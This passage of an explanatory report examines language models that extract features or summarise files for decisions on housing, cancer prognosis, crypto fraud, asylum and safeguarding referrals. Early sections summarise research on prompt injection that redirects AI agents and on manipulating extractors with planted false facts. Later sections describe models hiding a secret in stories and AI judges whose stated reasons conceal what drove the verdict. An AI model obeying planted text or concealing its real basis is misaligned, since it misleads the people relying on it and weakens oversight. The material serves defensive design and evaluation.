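At a threshold of 0.5, a letter with no relevant facts needs two false ones to count as urgent, but a letter with one true fact needs only one false one. This limits manipulation, but not enough to protect the queue. Using more features with smaller weights would reduce the effect of each false value, although text that corrupts several fields at once would partly cancel that benefit.

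Manipulation can also lower a score. If a landlord's reply is in the same file and leads the model to record no eviction notice, the parent's probability falls from 0.62 to 0.27. The office can prevent this by extracting facts from each person's documents separately and sending contradictions to staff.

### Tests of systems that pass on only fixed types of value

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar restriction on AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions. One model reads the untrusted text and may pass on only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. A second model takes the actions and never receives the text. The researchers measured how often each agent completed its task without interference, and how often planted text made it do something else.

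| Agent | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, restricted | Manipulated, unrestricted | Manipulated, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction stopped every attempt at manipulation. It didn't noticeably reduce performance in the first two tasks, where a few scores or a list of meeting times contained all the agent needed. The third agent worked from bug reports, which contain explanations that don't fit into fixed fields, and it completed about a third fewer tasks. This drop resembles the loss of accuracy in the haemorrhage study.

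The zeros are less reassuring for a housing office. Jacob and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if, for example, the scheduling agent revealed private calendar entries. They state that their method does not prevent someone from misleading the first model into passing on false information, and a dishonest applicant needs only a false "yes" in a permitted field. The shopping agent had some protection against this because it used the median score from many reviews, which one dishonest review rarely moves much. A housing application usually has only one author, so there is no set of independent accounts to take a median from.

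Applicants can also lie, and neither design detects a plausible lie. The validation gate requires a quotation for each value, but the applicant wrote the letter and can include a false statement for the model to quote. Publishing the weights helps honest tenants challenge mistakes, but it also lets dishonest ones work out which false claims would help them.

The office therefore has to verify some facts outside the letter. This matters most for letters with exactly two of the three facts, because at a threshold of 0.5 they are no longer urgent if either fact is false, while a letter with all three stays urgent if only one is false. Staff could ask applicants whose letters have two facts for a copy of the eviction notice or proof that a child lives in the home, and help the most urgent families while they wait for the documents.

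## Can the model still decide through its features?

Suppose the housing office adds a fourth entry to its schema, an overall urgency score from 0 to 10. The combining rule gives each point a weight of 0.4 and keeps its other weights. The language model still fills in a list, and a formula still determines the category. But the new score can add up to 4.0 to the log-odds, more than the 3.7 that an eviction notice, a child and an unsafe dwelling add together. If the model gives a letter a score of 10, the probability of urgency is at least 0.88, even if the letter contains none of those three facts.

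A language model can keep most of its influence over a decision even when its official role is only to extract features. This influence is easy to see when a feature requires a judgment, but harder to see when a rating carries information that its name doesn't indicate.

### From facts to verdicts

A useful test of a feature is how staff would settle a disagreement about it. They can reread a letter to see whether it mentions an eviction notice, but no sentence in it will settle whether the applicant is credible.

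Real schemas often mix the two. In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026) had Llama 4 Scout, an open model, read pre-treatment notes on 2,708 patients with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer. The model listed each patient's other illnesses and the sites the cancer had spread to. It also filled in seven yes/no features and scored physical condition and likelihood of survival, each from 0 to 100. The researchers prompted it to act as an oncology expert and to "extract or infer" the features.

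| Feature | What could settle a disagreement |
|---|---|
| The letter mentions an eviction notice | A sentence in the letter |
| The cancer has spread to the liver | A sentence in the notes |
| The patient is in pain | Usually a sentence, plus a rule about how recent it must be |
| The physical examination was abnormal | A list of findings that count as abnormal |
| The disease has had a complicated course | An agreed definition of "complicated" |
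| The patient has high-risk status | Nothing, until someone says what the risk is |
| Likelihood of survival, 0 to 100 | Nothing in the notes, only later outcomes |
| The applicant is credible | Evidence from outside the letter, if anything |

The model seems to have been more reliable near the top of this list. When it reported an illness that was missing from the hospital's coded records, reviewers found it was right in 266 of 269 sampled lung cancer cases and 242 of 251 colon cancer cases. For the seven yes/no features, the average F1 score against expert readings was 0.73 for lung cancer and 0.86 for colon cancer. The physical condition score correlated at only about 0.4 with the rating doctors had recorded on a standard scale.

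"High-risk status" shows that a loaded name can be a poor guide to what a feature measures. The model gave this label to 73% of patients with the earliest stage of lung cancer and 82% of those with the latest, so it barely separated them. In a regression that also included age, stage and the other yes/no features, lung cancer patients with the label died at a rate 29% lower than patients without it. This is probably because the label overlaps with features such as "complicated disease course", and the regression split their shared effect oddly. A doctor who saw "high-risk status: yes" on a patient's record would still expect it to raise the predicted risk.

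### When is a score the verdict under another name?

The extracted features improved prediction. Kiermeyer and colleagues measured this with the C-index, which is similar to the AUROC but measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients will die first. For lung cancer, the C-index was 0.64 with age, sex, stage and tumour type, 0.69 when they added embeddings of the notes, and 0.72 when they added the extracted features instead. For colon cancer, the figures were 0.66, 0.68 and 0.70, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

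Tumour stage had the most influence on the lung cancer predictions, followed by "complicated disease course", the survival score and the physical condition score. For colon cancer, the two scores came right after stage and age. The most influential information from the notes was therefore also the information that relied most on the language model's judgment. The team's comparison didn't include a model that used the extracted facts without the two scores, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from extracting facts and how much from the language model's own prognosis.

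The survival score predicts the same outcome as the whole system. This is fine if a hospital only wants accurate predictions, because the statistical model learns from past patients how much weight to give the score, which corrects its calibration and limits its influence. But if the hospital also wants public weights and contestable decisions, it should treat the score as a decision made by the language model. A patient who disputes a score of 35 has no fact to correct, and the hospital can't say what went into the number.

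The physical condition score is harder to classify. Doctors routinely use a patient's general condition as one fact among several, and a frail patient may still have a treatable cancer. The hospital could make the score more factual by splitting it into questions such as whether the patient can walk unaided or needs help washing.

Whether a feature counts as a verdict also depends on what the system decides. "The dwelling is unsafe" is one input when a system ranks letters by urgency, but it would be the decision itself in a system that decides which buildings to close. Designers should look for features that they can define only by referring to the category, and for features that can determine the category on their own. Such features get into schemas easily. The haemorrhage study's list, for instance, included "high-risk postpartum hemorrhage".

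### How a rating can carry more than its name

Leakage is information that a feature passes to the combining rule beyond what the feature's name states. Researchers have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models that classify images. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a system that must tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so these facts alone can't distinguish them. But if the network that detects these features gives "fur" a slightly higher score for cats and "tail" a slightly higher score for dogs, the next stage can identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

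Leakage can happen even if nobody trains the extractor on the outcome. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. None of the training or test images showed a 4 or a 5, so the true answer was always "no". They then trained a second network to predict from these two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, when it should have been right only 50% of the time. The probabilities still varied from image to image, roughly following the main way in which the images differed. That difference alone was enough to tell odd from even digits 86% of the time.

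The same thing could happen in the housing office. Suppose the model reports the probability U that a dwelling is unsafe, instead of a yes or no. Among letters from people in sound flats, it gives 0.3 to those fleeing a violent partner and 0.1 to the rest, perhaps because frightening letters resemble letters about dangerous homes. The schema has no feature for violence. A regression on past cases discovers that this small difference predicts urgency, and produces the rule:

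log-odds = −4 + 20·U

Letters about violence score 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88, and the others score 0.12. The ranking is good, but the weight is misleading because anyone who reads the rule will conclude that the condition of the flat matters a great deal, although all these flats are sound.

Correcting the record now does harm. If an inspector confirms that the flat is sound and staff change U from 0.3 to 0, the family's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.02. Havasi and colleagues describe the same problem in image classifiers, where the system loses any other information encoded in the number for "fur" when a person sets it to its true value.

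Leakage gets worse when the schema lacks an important feature. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the system had features for only two of them. Knowing those two facts determines the outcome in half the cases and leaves the other half to chance, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. When the researchers trained both stages together and let the features take graded values, the AUROC was 0.999, so the two features must also have carried information about the third fact.

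Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score for finding such gaps. The score is the information the features give about the outcome, divided by the information the features and the original input give together. In the three-fact example it would be 0.5, since the two features remove half the uncertainty about the outcome and the full input removes all of it.

### Does this apply to language models?

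Most of these experiments used small networks and images, and a language model that follows a prompt hasn't been trained to hide outcomes in its answers. But the digit experiment shows that information can be hidden without such training. A language model that rates something from 0 to 10 has read the whole letter, and anything in it can affect the rating.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a related effect in writing. They gave leading models of early 2026 a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in a story, but when a model had to choose which of two stories went with a given secret, it was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With jokes of about 12 words, the choices were close to chance, mainly because several models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was.

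A story is very different from a schema, but the comparison supports limiting the answers a model can give. Three yes/no values allow 8 combinations, while three ratings from 0 to 10 allow 1,331. A free-text field for "other relevant information" allows a practically unlimited number of answers. But narrow answers don't solve the problem of loaded features, because a single yes or no is enough to convey a verdict.

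### Testing for leakage

The housing office can test for leakage with letters that staff have read carefully. It fits one rule to the staff's values and another to the model's values for the same letters, then compares how accurately the two rules predict new cases. The model makes more reading errors than careful staff, so the rule fitted to its values should predict slightly worse. If that rule predicts clearly better, the model's values probably contain information that the feature names don't cover.

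Researchers have turned this idea into measures based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write C for a feature's true value, Ĉ for the extracted value, Y for the outcome and I for mutual information. A feature leaks information about the outcome if:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this excess for several designs, and also how much more two extracted features reveal about each other than their true values do. One design scored almost zero on both measures because it predicted the outcome from the image and bypassed its features. An office therefore also has to check that the features affect the decision. Estimates of mutual information can also be unstable. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on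 the classifier they used to estimate it.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a simpler test. They rank the features by how strongly the true values relate to the outcome, then try to predict the outcome from only the least relevant ones. The true values should predict it poorly. If the extracted values do much better, they contain information from somewhere else. They also found that image classifiers with accurate features did not reliably score well on their other measures of quality, so an office can't assume that a high F1 score rules out leakage.

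### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to pass on only yes/no values. In the housing example, 0.3 and 0.1 both become "no", which removes the hidden signal but also the system's ability to recognise letters about violence. On one artificial dataset in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a network was right 99.5% of the time with graded values and 48.6% of the time with yes/no values, so nearly all of its apparent skill had come from leakage.

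Havasi and colleagues agree that yes/no values stop the leakage they studied, and they attribute the lost accuracy partly to missing features. The office should therefore treat a large drop in accuracy as a sign that its schema is incomplete, and look for the missing fact. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a long list of yes/no features, even meaningless ones, can describe an image well enough to predict things that are not on the list.

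Another remedy is to hide the purpose of the extraction. A prompt that asks whether a letter mentions an eviction notice doesn't need to say that the office is ranking letters by urgency. Leaving this out takes no extra work and makes the model less likely to fit its answers to a conclusion. It is only a partial remedy, because the digit network was given no information about odd and even numbers either, and a language model can often infer why someone wrote to a housing office.

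The office can also extract each feature in a separate call. People who rate several qualities at once often let an overall impression influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports a possible case in grading language learners' writing. A human rater's overall grades correlated more strongly with the reference scores for complexity (0.763) than the same rater's separate complexity grades did (0.737). Language models showed a similar pattern.

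Models may be no more prone to the halo effect than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared them on two sets of essays, using a measure on which higher values mean a stronger halo. On one set, the median model scored 0.19 and the human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the median model scored 0.37 and the human raters scored 0.53 and 0.59. The paper leaves the question open because the values changed a lot with the calibration method.

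Telling the model to score each concept independently is a weaker safeguard than using a separate call for each. *REC-CBM* (2026) includes this instruction in its grading prompt and asks for evidence for each concept, but the model still returns all the scores in one answer. Even with separate calls, the model reads the whole letter every time. A stricter design would use one call to find the passages about the flat and another to judge those passages without the rest of the letter.

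### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real lists of features are almost always incomplete, so a system that uses nothing else will be inaccurate, and few people will want it. The paper proposes keeping the extra information but training the system to predict well when a person has supplied the true value of every named feature, so corrections should still work.

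In a test on bird species, a system with 22 named features and 500 unnamed numbers was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a stricter system with almost no leakage. The weights stayed fairly reliable, since an average of 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species were the same in both systems. Two training runs of the stricter system overlapped about as much. Without the special training, the average was only 2.0.

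This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always make weights misleading or corrections harmful. It is less persuasive for decisions about people, because the 500 unnamed numbers could encode a writer's dialect or ethnicity, and nobody could object to them by name. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models can learn such shortcuts, but regards this as a problem for neural networks in general. A housing office that limits the model partly to keep dialect out of the decision can't set the problem aside as easily. It would do better to use the leaky system only as a benchmark.

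### Finding out which component decides

Many systems contain several models, rules and checks, and the component that writes the explanation may have had no effect on the result. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, developed a method called decision-source attribution to find out which component was responsible. It treats the system as a program that researchers can run again with parts switched off:

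1. For each component, choose a neutral output in advance. A language model that is off gives no verdict, a check that is off lets everything through, and a rule that is off never fires.
2. Run a case again with one component's output replaced by the neutral one. If the decision changes, that component was a cause of it.
3. Repeat this for every combination of components, and share the credit among them by Shapley value.

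The third step is necessary because two components may each be enough to produce the decision, so that switching off either one alone changes nothing. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages how much a component adds over every possible order of switching the components on.

Take a language model L and a fixed rule R, and write v for the probability that the system flags a case when only the listed components are on. The model's credit is:

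credit of L = ½ · [v(L) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(L and R) − v(R)]

Suppose the rule always flags a certain transaction, while the model flags it in 4 of 10 runs. The model's credit is ½ · (0.4 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.2. The rule's credit is ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0.4) = 0.8. The credits add up to 1, the probability of a flag when the model and the rule are both switched on.

Credit can also be negative. If a model always flags a case and a later check always cancels the flag, the model gets +0.5 and the check gets −0.5. These credits sum to zero because the case never ends up flagged.

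### One rule decides and a model explains

Chaughule and colleagues applied the method to a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. One language model gathers evidence, and another component retrieves legal clauses. A language model acting as judge, Llama 3.1 8B, then gives a verdict and cites the clauses. A further check cancels the judge's flag if the clauses don't support it. A fixed rule called the override flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90.

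The team tested 80 lawful transactions as controls and 40 hard cases with links to suspicious wallets. Only 8 of the hard cases were themselves illicit. The table shows the average credit for flagging a case.

| Cases | Override | Judge | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 lawful transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The system's average probability of flagging a case was 0.587, and the override's credit was about 94% of that. The judge received credit only on lawful transactions, where every flag was a false alarm, and the check cancelled most of those false alarms.

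The override was poor at identifying illicit transactions. On new cases, the system flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 lawful ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and every flag came from the override. The rule was simple to read, but it mostly repeated the judgment of the neural network that produced the wallet scores, which makes the wallet score a loaded feature.

The audit also found that, in early runs, the software had cut off the end of long prompts without warning. When the team reproduced this fault with a short limit, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of the 120 cases. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the fault, because the judge had so little influence on the results for new cases that they hardly changed.

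The judge's written reasons didn't reveal any of this. When the researchers hid the risk score and swapped the legal clauses for ones that didn't apply, the judge still flagged 90% of the cases they had written to describe clear violations. It often quoted an irrelevant clause word for word, and the quotation passed the system's automatic search. *Value Leakage* (2026) similarly reports that AI graders favoured answers according to the name of the model that had supposedly written them, but none of the graders' 1,500 visible explanations mentioned the names.

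### Following a score from elsewhere

The judge also saw a separate risk score for each transaction, and Chaughule and colleagues tested whether its verdicts were based on the evidence or just followed the score. They showed it the same evidence with a score of 0.10 and then with 0.90. The table shows the resulting rise in the share of cases flagged, in percentage points, for four open models. The readable cases described the suspicious activity in words, while the Bitcoin cases contained mostly unnamed numbers. The original prompt included an instruction to match the verdict to the score's risk level, and the neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate.

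| Model | Readable cases, original prompt | Readable cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin cases, original prompt | Bitcoin cases, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The zero for Qwen2.5 14B doesn't show that it resisted the score, because it never flagged anything in that test. Some of the larger figures also look worse than they are. The original prompt almost required the models to follow the score, and relying on a decent detector is reasonable when the other evidence is unreadable. But when the team gave Llama 3.1 8B readable evidence that contradicted the score, it followed the wrong score in 96% of its answers, compared with 16% for the 70B model. All four models are old, and current ones may resist better.

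An extractor can be swayed in the same way. A file may contain an earlier risk score or a colleague's note that the family is "high priority", and the model may read the facts to fit it. Even one irrelevant sentence can have an effect. The 12–13 point shift that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* found came from adding a sentence that said a famous person, such as Elon Musk, backed the business model under assessment.

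Hiding a score from the last model in a chain doesn't make its reading independent if an earlier model saw the score. When Chaughule and colleagues hid the score this way, the evidence passed to the last model still predicted whether the score had been high or low, with an AUROC of 0.80. The model that gathered the evidence had seen the score and investigated differently depending on it, for example by looking up a different number of wallets. An office that wants an independent reading has to remove earlier scores before the first model receives the file.

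### Two published systems

Chaughule and colleagues also ran smaller tests on two systems by other researchers. One of them, OCR-APT, looks for cyberattacks. A graph-based detector selects suspicious activity, and a language model writes a report on it. The team gave the language model 8 malicious examples and 18 harmless ones, and it described all 26 as attacks. It did so again when the team removed the alarming wording from the prompt and asked for an explicit verdict, so the detector's selection alone determined the result.

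In RiskTagger, a language model grades how strongly a cryptocurrency address is suspected of money laundering, and the software converts every grade of suspicion into the same label. When the team ran identical inputs twice, the grade changed for 21 of 40 addresses, but the label changed for at most one address in each group of 20. The conversion rule hid the model's instability, but it also made grading the strength of suspicion pointless. Both tests used a small Llama model instead of the systems' original models, so they show more about how the systems are built than about how well they perform.

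### Applying the test to features

The same method works on individual features. The housing office can take 1,000 past letters, set the overall urgency score to its average in every letter, and count how many letters change category. If only ten do, the score has little effect on the categories and the office can drop it. If 300 do, the language model is effectively deciding those 300 cases, and staff should read them to learn which facts the score reflects. They can then add those facts to the schema, remove the score, and measure how much accuracy the system loses.

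## What happens when a person decides from the model's summary?

Many public bodies have a language model summarize a file and leave the decision to an official. No schema controls what goes into the summary, so how well the official can check the model depends on how much of the original file the official still reads. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, now uses this design for asylum claims, and enough is public about its tools to judge how well the design works.

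### The Home Office's asylum tools

Caseworkers decide whether a claimant can stay in the UK as a refugee, and much of their evidence is an interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns this transcript into a short summary. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat assistant that finds and summarizes official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both as aids that cannot replace any part of the decision.

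The Home Office tried out both tools in 2024, comparing caseworkers who had a tool with colleagues who did not.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
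| Survey replies | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |
| Doubted its accuracy | 23% "not fully confident" | 5% "not confident" |

The summaries cut the time spent on a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, from roughly 72 minutes in the comparison group to 49. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions upheld a similar proportion in both groups. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed about the summaries thought the tool had influenced their decisions.

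Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers received it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot's reassuring results apply only to checked summaries. The pilot couldn't show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty summary, which is the main risk in everyday use.

The interviews are weak evidence too, because people often can't tell what has influenced them. The survey had only 26 replies, so 23% is six people. Byline Times (2025) cites a more worrying report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the summaries said they had received incorrect information.

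### What happened after the pilot

All asylum caseworkers have had the policy search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026. These dates come from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report dated 12 October 2026 by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group. The report is based on six months of parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. The group identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

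The investigation found that Home Office specialists had checked only 203 summaries between April and July. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, confirms from a freedom of information reply that 45 of them failed and 139 passed. The other 19 are unaccounted for. Specialists then re-examined 56 failed or flagged summaries, and 30 failed this second review. That makes 22% of the sample unfit for use by the first review, or 15% by the second, compared with 9% in the pilot.

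It is harder to tell whether the summaries got worse, because the specialists now apply a different standard. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency with the facts. The marking form also has a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The new failure rate may therefore understate how often summaries leave out important facts, which is the problem that matters most to claimants.

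The 203 checks covered about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. A random sample of 203 gives the failure rate to within about six percentage points, whether there are 7,000 summaries or 70,000, so the low percentage, which has attracted a lot of attention, is not a problem for measuring quality. It does matter for individual claimants. If the sample was representative and 15% of all summaries were unfit for use, there were about 10,000 bad summaries in those four months, and the checks found 30 of them.

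Caseworkers report few problems. Illingworth found that an inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months, but the low number probably reflects how rarely people use such inboxes more than the quality of the summaries. Checks on the policy search tool are even weaker. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing of that tool had stopped.

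Open Rights Group also disputes the claim that the tools save time. Since April 2026, caseworkers have made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. It's unclear whether the tools contributed to this slowdown, since staffing and the mix of claims could also have changed, but the minutes saved on each transcript haven't led to faster decisions overall.

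Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent evaluation. The Home Office replied in a statement to WIRED that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions and that the tools "do not make decisions on claims" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). It added that it regularly monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations. Open Rights Group says the independent inspector of borders and immigration has asked it for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

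### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

The Home Office's defence relies on caseworkers reading the evidence themselves. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, then-minister Alex Norris said that they must read all of it. Illingworth doubts that this requirement is compatible with the time savings. The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, so Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

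That conclusion goes a little too far. Someone who already knows the outline of a case can read a transcript faster without skipping any of it, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the evaluation doesn't report how much of each transcript people read, so we can't tell whether they skipped parts.

How carefully caseworkers check the summary against the transcript makes a big difference to claimants. Suppose 150 of 1,000 summaries leave out or distort something important. If caseworkers read the whole transcript and notice 90% of these faults, 15 get through. If they skim it and notice 40%, 90 get through. (These detection rates are invented.) The language model and the official rule that a human decides are the same in both cases.

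### Why a summary differs from a filled-in schema

Here are two possible summaries of the letter from the parent in the housing example, who had also rung every agency in town:

- "A parent with a four-year-old has received notice and must leave by the 30th."
- "The writer is in a dispute with a landlord and has already contacted several agencies."

Everything in the second summary is defensible, but a housing officer who read only that summary would probably give the letter low priority. Checking for invented facts would not catch the problem, which is the model's selection of what to include. That selection is a judgment about what matters in the case.

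With a schema, people decide in advance which facts to record, and the same list applies to everybody. Every record has a field for a child's age, so staff can see when it is unknown and ask about it. A summary that doesn't mention a child looks complete. Staff also can't calculate how often summaries miss children unless somebody first decides that every summary should mention them, which amounts to writing a schema. The Home Office's 22% is an overall failure rate, so a claimant can't learn from it how often the model omits a date of arrest or the name of a persecutor.

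*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) shows how much a summary depends on how someone sets up the task. Turobov and Coyle used several methods to find the main themes in the same 63 United Nations documents. An analyst working with a custom version of GPT-4 found 12 themes, while a script that sent the documents to the model one at a time produced 57 overlapping ones. Turobov and Coyle reduced the 57 to nine using criteria they wrote themselves, and they conclude that whoever writes such criteria decides which themes exist. Five human experts also noticed implied relationships and unstated assumptions that the models missed. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may miss less, but people would still have to decide whose criteria to use.

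Critics of the tools make the same point about asylum. In a legal opinion for Open Rights Group, quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, they object that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" when the tools could have indexed the existing text.

One advantage of summaries over schemas is that they can include a fact nobody anticipated. Asylum claims vary widely, and a fixed list of fields could miss the detail a claim depends on. A sensible compromise would be an index to the transcript, in which the model lists every arrest, threat, injury and journey the claimant describes, with the date, place and page number. Specialists could measure the error rate for each kind of entry, and caseworkers would still have to read the pages to find out what happened.

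### Summaries of safeguarding referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service is a British public body that keeps lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer staff who may pose a risk, and caseworkers then decide what to do. In October 2026 the service published an official transparency record for a tool that summarizes these referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes much of the record.

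The tool processes the evidence in each referral that arrives through the online portal and lists the key information in a document. Each point has a citation to its source, which the Home Office's summaries lacked in the pilot. The summary is attached to the case when a caseworker first opens it at triage. According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make all decisions.

Software checks that each statement in the summary follows from the passages the tool retrieved. As Illingworth notes, these checks don't establish whether the tool retrieved the right passages. If the tool never retrieves the page with the most serious allegation, every statement in the summary can still be accurate and have a working citation.

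An omission here can be especially hard to discover. When the service is inclined to bar someone, it sends that person the information it is relying on and allows eight weeks for a response. If the summary leaves out an allegation and staff close the case at triage, the service sends nothing, and the mistake may go unnoticed unless somebody gets hurt.

The service tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, and then on about 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figure, according to Illingworth. Even a perfect result on 140 cases would not rule out rare failures. If the tool dropped a crucial allegation in one case in 100, there would be about a 24% chance of seeing no such error in 140 cases. With 1,200 referrals a month, the same error rate would affect about 12 people monthly.

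The record lists over-reliance by caseworkers as a risk. The service plans to address it with training, guidance, management oversight, quality checks and a rule that staff must review the source material. About 16 caseworkers share the referrals, so each handles three or four per working day. If the files averaged 60 pages, each caseworker would have more than 200 pages to read a day, and it would be tempting to let the summary replace some of that reading.

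### How readily do people defer to a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested for it in 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. One group got sound suggestions, while the other got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

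The doctors who saw sound suggestions scored 85% on average, and those who saw errors in three cases scored 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from those three cases, the errors lowered scores on them by about 28 points. This suggests that organizations can't count on training to prevent deference, although the trial was small and had no untrained doctors for comparison.

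Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong suggestion. In a 2023 study that did not involve a language model, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time.

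People don't always defer to the model, though. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing real cases. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores, and they rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with one, they said the algorithm relied too much on past records and lacked context.

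These results are compatible. The child welfare workers had information about the family that the algorithm lacked, which gave them grounds to overrule it. The doctors had only a written case and a plausible suggestion. A caseworker who relies on a summary is in a weaker position than either group, because their knowledge of the case comes from the summary itself. They can disagree with a risk score they are shown, but they can't object to an omission they don't know about. None of the three studies tested summaries, so this is an inference, but it suggests that the child welfare result offers little reassurance about them.

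### The official position in social care

On 20 November 2026, the UK government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adult social care. The press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), lists summarizing case notes and searching complex case histories among the recommended uses. The guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, welcomed it for keeping practitioners and their judgment central, and said organizations must take responsibility for how they use AI.

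So the official position, like the Home Office's, is that the model helps with the paperwork and a professional decides. The evidence in the announcement is also about time saved. In a pilot in Swindon, an AI tool cut the time social workers needed to write up an assessment of an adult's care needs from 4 hours to 1.5. The announcement gives no error rate.

The tool also cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. The government presents this as a benefit, and much of the lost hour may have been note-taking. But people use the conversation to explain what help they need, and a shorter one gives them less time to mention something the social worker didn't ask about. A pilot that measures only the length of conversations can't show whether the tool cut note-taking or time people needed to explain their situation.

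### Which safeguards would help?

An organization that wants to keep using summaries has four main ways to protect the people concerned.

| Safeguard | Faults it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A link from each statement to its source | False statements | An omission has no link to follow |
| The official reads the source before the summary | False statements and omissions | Uses up much of the time saved |
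| Specialists check a random sample | Both, if they count omissions as failures | Nearly all bad summaries go unchecked |
| The person concerned sees and corrects the summary | Both, especially omissions | Takes time, and may require a translator |

Links from a summary to its sources take little effort to add and are worth having. Some caseworkers in the Home Office pilot saved little time because the summary didn't show where its facts came from. The designers had left out the references to keep the pilot technically simple. But a link is useful only if someone follows it and reads the source carefully. Zhang and colleagues found that a genuine quotation may support only part of a claim.

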